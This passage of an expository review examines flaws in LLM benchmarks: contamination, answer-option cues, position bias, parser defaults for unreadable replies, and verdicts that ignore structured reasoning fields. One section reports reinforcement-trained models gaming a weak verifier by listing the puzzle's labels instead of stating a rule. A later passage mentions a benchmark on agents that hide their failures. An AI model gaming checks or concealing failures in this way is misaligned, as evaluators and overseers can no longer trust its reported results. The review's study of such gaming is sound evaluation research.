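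Some of that fall may come from the strangeness of the text. In a trial with 172 people on six of the easier problems, scores were 5.7% lower on the disguised versions. On the same problems, the average model lost 8.6%, but reasoning models lost 5.8%, about the same as the people. Strangeness doesn't explain why, on the two hardest levels, models lost more on languages with more speakers, as one would expect if they had been relying on knowledge of the language.

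The drop in scores doesn't measure contamination either. Khouja and colleagues also tested some models on five problems from the 2025 competition that were not yet online, and disguising them lowered scores by a similar amount. No model could have remembered those answers, so the disguise lowered scores by preventing the models from using their knowledge of the languages. Removing that knowledge is useful in a test of pure inference, but a similar disguise in a test of legal judgment would remove much of the knowledge a good lawyer relies on.

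Disguising the text does not always lower performance so much. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) replaced the terms in formal descriptions of games and found only a mild loss. The loss was smallest with random strings and largest with ordinary words that had unrelated meanings. Misleading replacement words can therefore add a difficulty of their own.

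### "None of the other answers"

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, tried a change that takes much less work and suits most multiple-choice questions. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. A model that remembers the old answer no longer finds it in the list, and has to reject each of the remaining options.

Researchers tested 16 models on MMLU, a public benchmark of exam questions, and on a private set of Spanish university entrance questions. On average, the models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private set, with losses ranging from 10% to 93%. On the English MMLU, accuracy fell from 89% to 65% for o3-mini, from 86% to 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 66% to 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

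Memorised answers can't explain most of these falls, because accuracy also halved on the private questions, which had never been public. Only the difference of 7 percentage points between the two sets could be a sign of contamination, and even that may reflect their differences in subject and difficulty. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of 9% suggests another cause. A model that could only guess without a memorised answer would get about 25% right on questions with four options. To score 9%, it must have been avoiding the new option, perhaps because "none of the others" is usually wrong in real exams, as Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest.

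The translated questions don't support the memory explanation either. If models had memorised the original wording, they should have lost more accuracy on the originals than on the translations. The paper's abstract reports that they did, but its averages show slightly larger losses on the translations. The average loss on MMLU was 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish, and on the private set it was 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in English. *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a later summary by the same researchers, calls the differences between languages minimal and refers only to "partial contamination effects". The method reasonably tests whether a model can rule out wrong answers, but a large loss doesn't show that the model had seen the right one.

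### Hindsight about events

When a benchmark's questions are about events, a model can learn the outcomes from its training data even if that data doesn't include the benchmark. A model asked to predict a 2019 election from the polls may have been trained on hundreds of articles about who won. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* cites evidence that telling models to pretend they don't know an outcome doesn't reliably make them behave that way.

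That study instead used a conflict that began after its models' training data ended, the war in the Middle East that broke out in late February 2026. The researchers asked the models 42 questions with checkable answers at 11 points between 27 February and 6 March, and supplied only news published up to each point. This rules out most hindsight, and the paper claims only that it "substantially" reduces leakage. Some hindsight could remain in the choice of dates, because the researchers selected turning points after the fact. The first falls on the day before the American and Israeli strikes, and a forecaster working in real time would not have known to ask about escalation on that day.

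Questions like these also expire, because a model trained later may have read how the war went. Evaluators then need new questions for each generation of models, and these may be easier or harder than the old ones. Comparing a model's accuracy before and after its cutoff therefore mixes the effect of memory with differences between the questions. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the same problem in detectors that examine a model's internal activity. A detector trained to tell old texts from new ones can succeed by picking up any difference between them. When the seen and unseen items came from the same dataset, one detector scored only 54.0 for items the model had seen once and 51.9 for items it had seen twice, where guessing would score 50.

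### Famous court decisions

Legal cases raise a harder problem, because past decisions are part of the law. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held that a drinks manufacturer could owe a duty of care to a woman who said she had found a snail in her ginger beer. Any model with a basic knowledge of negligence law knows this outcome, so it can't be tested on whether it would have decided the case correctly.

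The limit on what an agent may look up also applies to what a model remembers. The model may use rulings that predate the tested case, but not the ruling in that case or a later judgment that cites it, even though a lawyer working today would treat both as precedents.

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a model that recalled the outcome of a US federal appeal it was supposed to forecast using only what was known before the decision. The model gave a probability of zero to an outcome that did not occur, and all five claims behind its forecast described the court's decision, which came two weeks after the permitted date. A forecast from legitimate information gave 15%. Both forecasts are right when scored as yes-or-no verdicts, so accuracy alone would not have exposed the recall. Such leakage was unusual in legal prediction, which had the least leakage on average of the paper's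 tasks because most forecasts rested on precedent and procedural history from years before.

A common way to check whether models are recalling cases is to replace the names and citations. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) had a language model replace them with plausible invented ones while keeping the facts and the reasoning. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) ran a similar check on 406 questions from CaseHOLD, in which a model reads a passage from a court opinion and chooses which of five statements describes what an earlier case cited there decided. The tested models scored between 0.5 and 5.7 points lower with fictitious names and citations.

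One of them, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, scored 73.8% on the original text and 73.3% with the fictitious names. When the passage was replaced with just the citation of the earlier case, it still scored 41.7%, where guessing would give 20%. So it probably knew many of the cases but rarely needed that knowledge. A run with the five statements and no citation would show how much of the 41.7% came from clues in the statements themselves. Using knowledge of the cases would be a shortcut if CaseHOLD is meant to test reading, but part of the skill if it is meant to test knowledge of the law.

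A small loss after renaming is weaker evidence against memorisation when the facts are distinctive. For example, anyone who has studied negligence can recognise the snail in Donoghue v Stevenson without the parties' names. In Lan and colleagues' maths experiments, paraphrasing the questions but keeping the numbers preserved more than half of the advantage from training. DeepSeek-Math's accuracy on MATH fell from 37.3% to 30.0% with paraphrased questions, and to 20.4% when the numbers changed as well. A dispute has no numbers that can be changed so easily, and a new version with the same decisive facts has the same verdict, so a model that remembered the verdict would still be right.

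The safest cases for testing verdict prediction are therefore those decided after the model's training data ended, with all earlier law still available to the model. Few such cases exist at first, and appeals may later overturn some of the verdicts used as labels. Famous older decisions are better used as precedents for new disputes, such as one over a mouse in a tin of soup.

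## Schema shortcuts: the answer format gives points away

A newly decided dispute leaves a model no ruling to remember, but the model can still earn points from the schema, the prescribed form of its answer. These invented variants of the tenancy benchmark show four ways this can happen:

- Unbalanced labels: landlords won 130 of the 200 disputes, so a system that always answers "landlord" scores 65%.
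- Options that differ in style: the system chooses between two written rulings, and the right one is usually longer because its author took more care over it. Always choosing the longer ruling scores well.
- Checks that accept the right form without the right content: the system has to state the rule behind ten decided cases, and the harness checks only whether the answer gives the right winner in those ten. "The tenant wins cases 1, 4 and 7, and the landlord wins the rest" passes.
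- Defaults for unreadable answers: an LLM judge has to spot rulings that contain a mistake, and the harness counts any reply it can't read as a mistake spotted. A judge that returns gibberish catches every faulty ruling.

### Answering from the options alone

A simple way to check a multiple-choice test for such shortcuts is to hide the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave language models only the answer options from three datasets, much as Poliak and colleagues had shown their model only the hypotheses. The models beat a majority baseline in 11 of 12 cases, according to a summary in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026). Balepur and colleagues found no evidence that memorisation explained this result, and preferences for particular options did not fully explain it either. Sometimes a model could infer the hidden question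 from the options, such as one asking for a characteristic of penguins.

Ovcharov ran the same test on 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for appellate court candidates. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right answer is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one wrong answer is "perform various everyday transactions". Someone who knows that the Civil Code uses the word "minor" can choose between these two without reading the question.

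When shown the answer options without the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the right one 38.3% of the time, averaged over eight random orderings. Guessing would give 25%, and always choosing the option with the most words gives 30.1%. Ovcharov argues that the model was not simply recognising quotations from statutes. The stronger evidence for this is that neither of two models did clearly better on questions whose right answer appears word for word in a statute. Ovcharov's argument relies on a text search of Ukrainian legislation that found the answer to only 12.8% of the questions, but that figure counts the search as wrong whenever it didn't single out one option. With random guesses on those questions, the search would score about 33%.

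Deleting the questions that one model can answer blind doesn't fully fix the problem, because another model may still answer many of the rest. Ovcharov removed every question that Haiku got right in at least five of the eight orderings, which guessing would achieve on only 2.7% of questions. Haiku scored 20.4% blind on the remaining 8,128 questions, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

A blind score can also come from a habit of choosing one position. If a model picks position j with frequency q(j), and the right answer is there with frequency g(j), habit alone would earn it:

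H = Σ q(j)·g(j), summed over the four positions

Llama 3.1 8B answered A to 92% of the remaining questions, and A was right for 29% of them. This answer pattern would score 28.7%, which accounts for nearly all of the model's blind score. The table shows results for seven models on the filtered questions.

| Model | Blind score | Expected from position habit | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | 26.5 |
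| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.7% | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

Placing the right answer in each of the four positions more directly separates a model's position bias from its use of the options' content. If a model ignored the content, its accuracy with the answer at A would equal how often it picks A, and likewise for the other positions, so the four accuracies would add up to 100%. Sonnet 4.6 had a large position bias, with 12.2% accuracy when the answer was at A and 65.0% when it was at D, but its four accuracies added up to 142.7%. GPT-5.6 had almost no position bias and a total of 200.9%. Shuffling the options therefore removes the benefit of position bias but not a model's ability to recognise a plausible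 answer.

As with recalled cases in CaseHOLD, that ability is a shortcut only if the exam is meant to test applying the law to a question rather than just knowing it. Ovcharov did not test whether lawyers could do the same. A high blind score also doesn't measure how many points the options added. With the question visible, GPT-5.6 got 95.8% of a sample of the kept questions right and 96.0% of the deleted ones, so the guessable questions had hardly raised its score.

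The models might also have memorized the exam, because its answers have been public since July 2024. Ovcharov tested this by hiding one wrong option and asking for its exact wording. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the option almost word for word in 8.6% of the questions tested, which suggests some exposure, but it was no better at answering those questions blind.

Changing the options works better than filtering. In LEXam, a set of Swiss university law exams, the four-option questions list several statements and the options only refer to them, as in "i and iii". GPT-5.6 scored 22.8% on these blind, slightly below chance, and 80.8% with the question. On the Ukrainian exam, Ovcharov replaced the wrong options with correct answers to other questions, and Sonnet's blind score fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. Ovcharov calls the new set just as exploitable, because someone could avoid the model's choice. That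 seems too pessimistic, since avoiding Sonnet's choice and guessing among the other three options would score only about 28%.

### Surface cues in TruthfulQA

The style of the options can also reveal the correct answer. TruthfulQA tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions. People found they could answer its original multiple-choice version by looking for the odd one out, so its makers released a version that pairs each question with one true and one false answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found that style still distinguishes the true answers from the false ones in this version.

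They described each answer by six features: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, how many words it has, how long its words are and how varied its vocabulary is. A logistic regression, which adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a probability, then predicted whether the answer was true. Its input did not include the question. On questions left out of its training, it classified 68.9% of the 1,580 answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

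The main metric is the classifier's AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen true answer higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and this classifier's was 0.715.

Removing the count of negations lowered accuracy the most, to 62.5%. Negation partly reflects content, because the right reply to a question about a misconception is often "No". The same features did much better on HaluEval QA, a benchmark of accurate and hallucinated answers, with an AUC of 0.973. The hallucinated answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so most hallucinated answers could be identified by their length.

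To clean TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues developed a procedure called Audit-Prune:

1. Train the classifier on all the pairs and measure its AUC on questions left out of training.
2. Score each pair by how strongly its two answers follow the pattern that the classifier exploits.
3. Remove the pair with the highest score, then retrain the classifier and recalculate all the scores.
4. Repeat until the AUC is no higher than a chosen limit, here 0.53.
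5. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that can return without pushing the AUC over the limit.

The score of pair i is:

b(i) = Σ |β(f)|·|Δ(i,f)|, summed over the features f for which Δ(i,f) has the same sign as the average difference

Here β(f) is the classifier's weight for feature f, and Δ(i,f) is the true answer's value minus the false answer's, in standard deviations. For example, if the true answer has two standard deviations more negation than the false one, and the weight for negation is 0.8, negation adds 1.6 to the score. If the true answer is also shorter than the false one, its length adds nothing, because true answers in the benchmark are usually longer. Removing this pair would weaken the negation pattern.

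Audit-Prune kept 476 of the 790 pairs and lowered the AUC to 0.528 and the accuracy to 52.2%. Recalculating the scores after each removal was essential, because the AUC never fell below 0.583 when the researchers removed pairs in a fixed order.

The low AUC shows that the procedure reached its target, but the remaining pairs could still contain cues. The classifier has only six features, and the procedure chose the pairs to make it fail. Namjoo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a small language model, trained on the answers without the questions, chose the right one 83% of the time. Running such a model on the 476 pairs would be a harder test. However, some of what it picks up could be knowledge about the world, and a truthfulness test shouldn't try to remove that.

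The cleaning had little effect on how models rank. Across 14 open-weight models, most of them small and old, the rankings on the full and cleaned sets had a correlation of 0.915, where 1 would mean the same order. For random sets of 476 pairs, the correlation averaged 0.961, and 8% of these sets had a lower correlation than the cleaned set. The cues could still have raised all the models' scores by similar amounts.

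The effect was clearer on classifiers trained with TruthfulQA. Namjoo and colleagues built nine from existing language and text models and tested them on 131 new pairs with the cues reversed, so that the false answers had the negations, hedges and extra words. Training on the cleaned pairs instead of the full set significantly improved five of the nine. The classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, still below chance, and the one based on SmolLM2-1.7B rose from 42.7% to 63.4%. On 131 ordinary pairs, none of the nine changed significantly. The cues can therefore mislead a system trained on the benchmark, but the experiment doesn't show that a model never trained on TruthfulQA uses them when tested on it.

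### Listing the cases instead of finding the rule

A benchmark that isn't multiple choice can still reward an answer that explains nothing. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, labels each train eastbound or westbound, and asks for the shortest logical rule that explains the labels. If train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is that trains with a red car go east. Some models instead repeated the labels, answering that train 0 goes east and train 1 goes west.

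A program that checks only the labels accepts this list. The same rule can be written in many ways, so the program tests the answer on the trains in the puzzle instead of comparing it with a single correct text. It accepts any answer that picks out every eastbound train and no westbound one. The list does this by repeating the labels that came with the puzzle.

Helff and colleagues caught these answers by renaming the trains and cars and checking the same answers again. A rule about red cars still works when train 0 becomes train t1, but a list that mentions train 0 no longer applies to anything. The renaming also caught lists written as rules, such as GPT-5's rule that a train goes east if it has any of several cars listed by name.

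All the models that gave such answers were trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks answers and rewards correct ones. GPT-5 and Olmo 3 models gave them, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. Across all the models, 40 of these answers came from the ten easier levels and 458 from the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini gave none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

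Such comparisons can't isolate the cause, because the models differ in more than their training method. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of the same model, rewarding one for passing the label check and the other for passing the check after renaming. Only the first copy learned to pass the label check with answers that failed after renaming. This is good evidence that training with a weak check can produce the shortcut, though only for one kind of puzzle.

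Renaming would miss a list that identifies each train by its full description, such as "a short red car followed by a long blue one", because the descriptions don't change. Testing the answer on trains not in the puzzle would catch this kind of list too.

LLM judges can also return correctly formatted replies with no content. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) reports judges that returned valid but empty JSON, the structured text format the harness expected. A harness that checks only whether the JSON is valid would record these replies as successful judgments.

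### Unreadable replies that count as verdicts

The harness also needs a rule for replies it can't parse. In *Verifiable abstention makes AI leak diagnosis accountable in urban water distribution networks*, Mu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that recommends where to dig for leaking pipes. Before anyone digs, a language model audits a summary of the evidence and can reject the recommendation. If the harness can't parse the model's reply, it counts it as a rejection.

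The auditor was tested on 64 corrupted summaries that satisfied every rule in its prompt but made no sense as a whole, for example because the probabilities added up to more than one. With the original prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro caught none of them. It appeared to catch two, but only because its replies to those two were unreadable.

After Mu and colleagues added a clause asking the auditor to reject any other inconsistency, it made 55 rejections, of which 49 were real judgments and six were defaults. The defaults made little difference overall, but all six fell on one type of corruption, a summary that named no area to search. The auditor seemed to catch seven of those 16 summaries, but only one of the seven rejections was a real judgment.

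Rejecting by default is sensible in use, because a needless excavation is expensive, but default rejections are a misleading measure of the auditor's judgment. Mu and colleagues counted them separately, so the real catch rate is known.

A parser can also misread a clear verdict. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a parser that searched an LLM judge's reply for "CORRECT" before "INCORRECT". Since the longer word contains the shorter one, the parser recorded every "INCORRECT" as "CORRECT". The researchers noticed that the results were impossible because they had read replies with the wrong answer, "Venus".

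Treating unreadable replies as ties can make a poor judge look good. *Aletheia* (2026) reports that a small model ranking computer programs gave a readable verdict only 43% of the time. The model still scored well on Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, because the measure effectively treated unreadable verdicts as ties. On a measure that counted them as failures, the model did worse than guessing.

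Leaving these replies out can also bias the results, because they may not be a random sample. In *AMEL* (2026), 7.09% of 84,088 replies had no readable yes-or-no verdict. Most of these came from two models, Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, which often gave conditional answers beginning with phrases like "This depends on". If a model hedges mainly on difficult cases, leaving out the hedged replies raises its measured accuracy.

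### Biases that change the verdict without earning points

An answer format can change a verdict without raising the score. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten models on 20 moral dilemmas, using 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Someone who approves of an action should answer "yes" to "Do you approve?" and "no" to "Do you oppose?", but the models often gave the same answer to both.

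That could happen because a model prefers a word, a printed position or the act of giving an affirmative verdict. To separate word from position, Huang asked both questions with "yes" printed first and with "no" printed first. For each order, d is the rate at which the model endorses the action when "yes" means endorsement, minus the rate when "no" does. A consistent model has a d of 0, and a model that always says "no" has a d of −1. The two effects are then:

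position = ½·(d(yes first) − d(no first))

word = ½·(d(yes first) + d(no first))

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, d was −0.91 with "yes" first. The reported effects imply a d of about −0.49 with "no" first. This gives a position effect of −0.21, toward the option printed last, and a word effect of −0.70, toward "no". (Huang warns that the harness couldn't decode some of this model's replies.)

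Sonnet 4.5's bias seems to have been toward the word "no" itself, since it showed no clear preference for either verdict when the options were labeled A and B. Huang's method assumes that the two questions are opposites, but someone who neither approves nor opposes could reasonably answer "no" to both. A model that did so out of neutrality should also have given the negative verdict to both questions when the labels were A and B.

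GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning showed the reverse pattern. Its yes-or-no answers looked nearly balanced, with a d of −0.08 and a word effect of −0.03. With the neutral labels, it leaned toward the affirmative verdict by 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible effect. Reversing the question and the order of the options would not have revealed this lean, because in a yes-or-no question the word "yes" always goes with the affirmative verdict.

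These biases distort a model's answers, but they are shortcuts only when they raise its score. Huang's dilemmas have no gold labels, so a preference for "no" can't earn points on them. On a benchmark with labels, the effect follows the same formula as the cues in a judge's prompt. Saying "no" regardless of the case raises a model's accuracy if "no" is right more often than the model would otherwise be, and lowers it if "no" is right less often.

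Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify the decisions. Two classifying models found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 replies and never recorded opposite decisions. The results also agreed well with numerical ratings of the same actions. This method avoids forcing a verdict into a single word, but it adds another model whose errors someone has to check.

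### Designing the schema

Balancing the labels, so that each verdict and each position is right equally often, means that always giving the same answer scores no better than guessing. A stricter method is to score cases in pairs. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) pairs computer functions, one with a security flaw and one without, and gives credit only if both verdicts are right. A modified version of gpt-oss-20b wrote "vulnerable" for both functions in 99% of pairs. Those answers would get about half the points if each function were scored separately, but the model scored only 0.6% on pairs. A balanced set doesn't reflect how often each verdict occurs in practice, so an evaluator who wants to predict real accuracy should also report the accuracy for each verdict and weight it by the real frequencies.

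Evaluators should permute the options and average the results over the orders. For yes-or-no questions, they should also reverse the question and try neutral labels. Permuting doesn't help when a model can recognise the correct option by its content or style. Running the test with the question hidden can detect this problem. Evaluators should repeat this check with each stronger model, since on the Ukrainian exam it found no problem with Haiku but did with GPT-5.6.

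Case names should be neutral too. A file called "tenant_wins_014" reveals the answer, and even a meaningless case number lets a system list the outcome for each case instead of stating a rule. If the task is to find a rule, the harness should change the names after the system has answered and check that the rule still works.

Unreadable replies should count as failures, never as correct verdicts or successful catches. *SLMJury* (2026) gives them no credit for accuracy and also records them in a separate instruction-following rate. The separate rate matters because the parser may be at fault. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pattern-matching parser failed to find an answer in 98.7% of one 1.7-billion-parameter model's replies to the easier questions in ARC, a set of school science problems. A score near zero would be a poor measure of that model's knowledge of science.

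How unreadable answers are scored can change a result a lot or hardly at all. When Llama 3.1 8B was shown the questions in the filtered part of the Ukrainian exam, it gave readable answers to only 202 of 400. It scored 42.6% on those, but would have scored 21.5% if the rest had been marked wrong. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), the error rate for five of seven models changed by less than 2 points depending on whether unreadable ratings were counted as positive, counted as negative or dropped.

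When it is unclear how to count unreadable comparisons, evaluators can report a range. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports one for how often a safety judge changes its verdict when its policy is reworded. For one judge, 153 of 735 comparisons were unreadable. The upper figure counts all 153 as changed verdicts, and the lower figure leaves them out. The lower figure should instead count them as unchanged, because leaving them out assumes that they would have changed as often as the readable ones.

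## Structured reasoning that does not decide the verdict

Before giving a verdict, many systems must fill in fields such as findings of fact, a checklist, or scores on a rubric (a list of criteria). These fields are meant to let people check and correct the decision. For example, a housing adviser who sees that the system wrongly marked the rent as unpaid could correct that field and expect the verdict to change with it.

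This works only if the fields decide the verdict. A model can instead form a verdict directly from the case and write fields that have no effect on it. This is direct verdict use inside a pipeline, with the model itself supplying the verdict. The verdict may well be right, so a good score is evidence that the model can decide such cases, but not that it does so by applying the criteria.

### A worked example with three criteria

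Suppose a tenant gets the deposit back only if the tenant left the carpet undamaged, paid all the rent and returned the keys. Each criterion counts as 1 if the system marks it as met and 0 if not. Since all three are required, the verdict is their product:

V = carpet × rent × keys

If the system marks all three as met, V is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 and the tenant wins. An experimenter then changes the rent field to unmet, leaves the lease and letters unchanged, and asks for the verdict again. V is now 1 × 0 × 1 = 0, so the landlord must win. A model that still answers "tenant" isn't taking its verdict from the fields.

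The experimenter has to choose an edit that changes the verdict the fields imply. If the rent and keys are both marked unmet, the landlord wins whatever the carpet field contains, so a model that ignores an edit to the carpet field will seem to have followed it. The three fields have eight combinations of met and unmet, each with three possible single-field edits. Only six of these 24 edits change the implied verdict. A model whose first verdicts all matched its fields could ignore every edit and still match the edited fields in the other 18 cases, or 75%.

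### Editing the fields

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran this kind of test on 12 open-weight language models. They chose four tasks in which a fixed function C computes the verdict from the fields:

- RiceChem: the model marks items on a checklist as true or false for a chemistry student's answer, and the grade is the number of true items.
- AVeriTeC: the model answers yes-or-no questions about a claim, then calls the claim supported or refuted.
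- TabFact: the model writes a query that checks a statement against a table, and the query's result is the verdict.
- CRUXEval: the model lists the values of a short program's variables line by line, then gives the program's output.

When the model's fields were right, the researchers introduced an error that should change the verdict. When the fields were wrong, they replaced them with the correct ones. The case stayed the same, and the model continued from the edited fields, writing only the verdict. In one RiceChem case, Qwen-3 8B marked seven items true and gave a grade of 7. After the researchers changed one item to false, it gave a 6, as it should.

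The two main measures are:

consistency = (1/N) · Σ [C(m_i) = y_i]

strong faithfulness = (1/N) · Σ [C(m_i) = y_i and C(m_i*) = y_i*]

Here m_i are the fields the model wrote for case i, and y_i is its verdict. The edited fields are m_i*, and the verdict after the edit is y_i*. Each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not. The table averages results over the 12 models.

| Task | Verdict matches own fields | Verdict matches edited fields | Matches both times |
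|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| AVeriTeC | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| TabFact | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| CRUXEval | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Of the verdicts that matched the model's own fields, 28% on RiceChem and about half on CRUXEval did not match the edited fields. Unreadable replies probably explain some of the low figures. Llama 3.2 3B scored zero on every TabFact measure, including accuracy, although guessing between TabFact's two possible answers would be right about half the time.

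Consistency alone is weak evidence that the fields matter. Somov and colleagues trained Qwen-3 8B to prefer replies that followed edited fields over replies that kept the old verdict. On AVeriTeC, its consistency rose from 72% to 93% and its accuracy from 63% to 92%, but the share of verdicts that matched the fields both before and after the edit went from 31% to 29%. On RiceChem, that share rose from 52% to 73%, so the training can work. Mismatches are also easy to overlook. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen-3 8B gave a student 6 points with only four items marked true, and the paper describes the checklist as supporting the 6.

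### Bypass or difficulty combining the fields

A model might fail to follow an edit because it is bad at combining the fields, for example at counting the true items. To remove this difficulty, Somov and colleagues gave eight of the models a tool that computed the verdict, so that the model had only to pass on the fields. The gap between consistency and strong faithfulness fell below 3 points in most combinations of model and task. (Its original size is uncertain in places. For Qwen-3 8B on AVeriTeC, it is 63 points in this experiment and 41 in the main results.)

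They conclude that much of the gap came from difficulty with the computation, but on CRUXEval they take the same result as evidence that models had bypassed the fields. The result can't distinguish these explanations because the tool removes both causes by doing the computation and leaving the model no verdict of its own to write.

On RiceChem, larger models generally followed the edits better, which fits the idea that small models struggle to count. On CRUXEval, the largest model, Qwen3-235B, matched its own fields 74% of the time but the edited fields only 17%, less often than the smallest Qwen model did. A model that good at tracing programs should have little trouble using an edited value, so it was probably working out the output from the code rather than the fields. Llama 3.1 70B followed 47% of the CRUXEval edits, so this is not true of every large model.

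Ignoring a false edit can be reasonable. One CRUXEval program adds 1 to 3 and doubles the result, and the edit changes the intermediate value from 4 to 7. A model that answers 8 instead of 14 has given the program's real output. The standard prompt didn't tell the models that the fields might be changed or that the fields took priority over the case. When a stronger prompt told them to treat the fields as the ultimate truth, the share of AVeriTeC verdicts that matched both times rose from 50% to 76% for Qwen-3 32B and from 59% to 75% for Llama 3.1 70B. Somov and colleagues call the benefit of stronger prompts limited, which better describes the two 8-billion-parameter models they highlight. The stronger prompt also lowered Qwen-3 32B's ordinary accuracy from 72% to 58%.

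A model that rejects a false field may still have based its first verdict on the fields it wrote itself. Corrected fields avoid this problem because they agree with the case. Most models followed corrections less often than false edits, which is evidence that their verdicts do bypass the fields. But the corrections cover only cases where the model got the fields wrong, which are probably harder.

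Bypassing the fields can also make verdicts more accurate. Eleven of the models averaged 82% on AVeriTeC without a checklist and 61% with one. The gap may arise partly because the instructions don't explain how the yes-or-no answers combine into a verdict, so a model has to infer the rule from the examples in the prompt.

### How much of a verdict its rubric explains

Editing the fields directly tests whether the verdict bypasses them, but only where a fixed rule gives the right verdict. An LLM judge's rubric often has no such rule. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how well a judge's scores on the criteria predict its overall verdict. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. For each request, the judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict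 on the same five-point scale.

They fitted the overall verdict o_i as a weighted sum of the five scores f_ij:

o_i = β0 + Σ β_j·f_ij + ε_i

The weights β_j are the same for all requests, and ε_i is what the scores leave unexplained. Schematic adherence is the share of the variation in the verdicts that the fitted values ô_i explain, where ō is the average verdict:

R² = 1 − Σ(o_i − ô_i)² / Σ(o_i − ō)²

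They also fitted a version with squares and products of the scores, and reported whichever R² was higher. This was 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.55 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. QwQ-32B reached 0.48 with extended reasoning and about 0.40 without. DeepSeek-R1-32B reached 0.29 with reasoning but only 0.10 to 0.13 without, so in that case its scores explained little of the variation in its verdicts.

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't implement their rubrics. A rubric may be incomplete, though, and a judge could prefer an answer for a good reason that none of the five criteria covers, such as a better grasp of what the user wanted. This would still break the prompt's instruction to use only the listed criteria, but the verdict itself needn't be wrong.

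Another reply is that the weights should vary by task. The prompt asked the judge to consider how much each criterion mattered for the particular task, but the formula uses the same weights for every task. Suppose half the requests are factual and half are creative, and a judge decides the factual ones entirely on correctness and the creative ones entirely on style. If the two scores are independent and have equal variance, the best single set of weights is one half for each criterion, and R² is only 0.5 even though every verdict follows exactly from the rubric.

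This second reply is much weaker if the criteria rise and fall together. With a correlation of r between the two scores, the unexplained share in the example is (1 − r)/2. Feuer and colleagues report correlations above 0.93 between most criteria. If that holds for individual judgments as well as for average scores per model, differences in weighting would leave about 3.5% unexplained in the example, far less than the 87% to 90% for DeepSeek without reasoning. Unreadable scores, which the harness recorded as ties, are another possible cause. They made up 8% to 40% of DeepSeek's scores on the criteria, depending on the setting.

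Repeating the same comparisons would help distinguish these explanations. If the unexplained part of the verdicts stays the same, the judge is probably applying an unlisted criterion or different weights. If it changes from run to run, it is noise.

A high R² doesn't rule out a bypass either. The judge writes all its scores and the verdict in a single reply, so if it already favors answer A, it can rate A higher on every criterion. The scores would then predict the verdict perfectly without having determined it, and they would be highly correlated across criteria, as they are here.

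The rubric seems to explain much more when the data are the benchmark's final scores for whole models. On these scores, the weighted sum has an R² of 0.998, and the version with squares and products reaches 1.000. Feuer and colleagues argue that the ranking method hides the judges' inconsistency. The perfect fit may simply be overfitting, since that version has 21 adjustable coefficients and none of their sets contains more than 12 models. If each model is one data point, it could fit almost any scores perfectly.

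### Letting code compute the verdict

The most direct way to prevent a bypass is to keep the model from writing the verdict. In *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model answers yes-or-no questions about a record of an AI agent's actions, and ordinary code extracts values such as prices. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, then computes the verdict from explicit rules.

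In one example, a user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel starting on the day of arrival. The agent spends $750, but the flight lands on 16 March and the hotel booking starts on 15 March. The agent meets the budget rule but breaks the date rule, so the verdict is "unsafe".

Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement of 16.6% over a plain LLM judge on three benchmarks, and the accuracies in their main table give an average gain of about 17.7 percentage points. The gain was about 9 points on VitaBench (everyday tasks such as ordering food), 16 on Agent-SafetyBench and 28 on Deceivers, which tests whether a judge can tell when an agent has hidden a failure.

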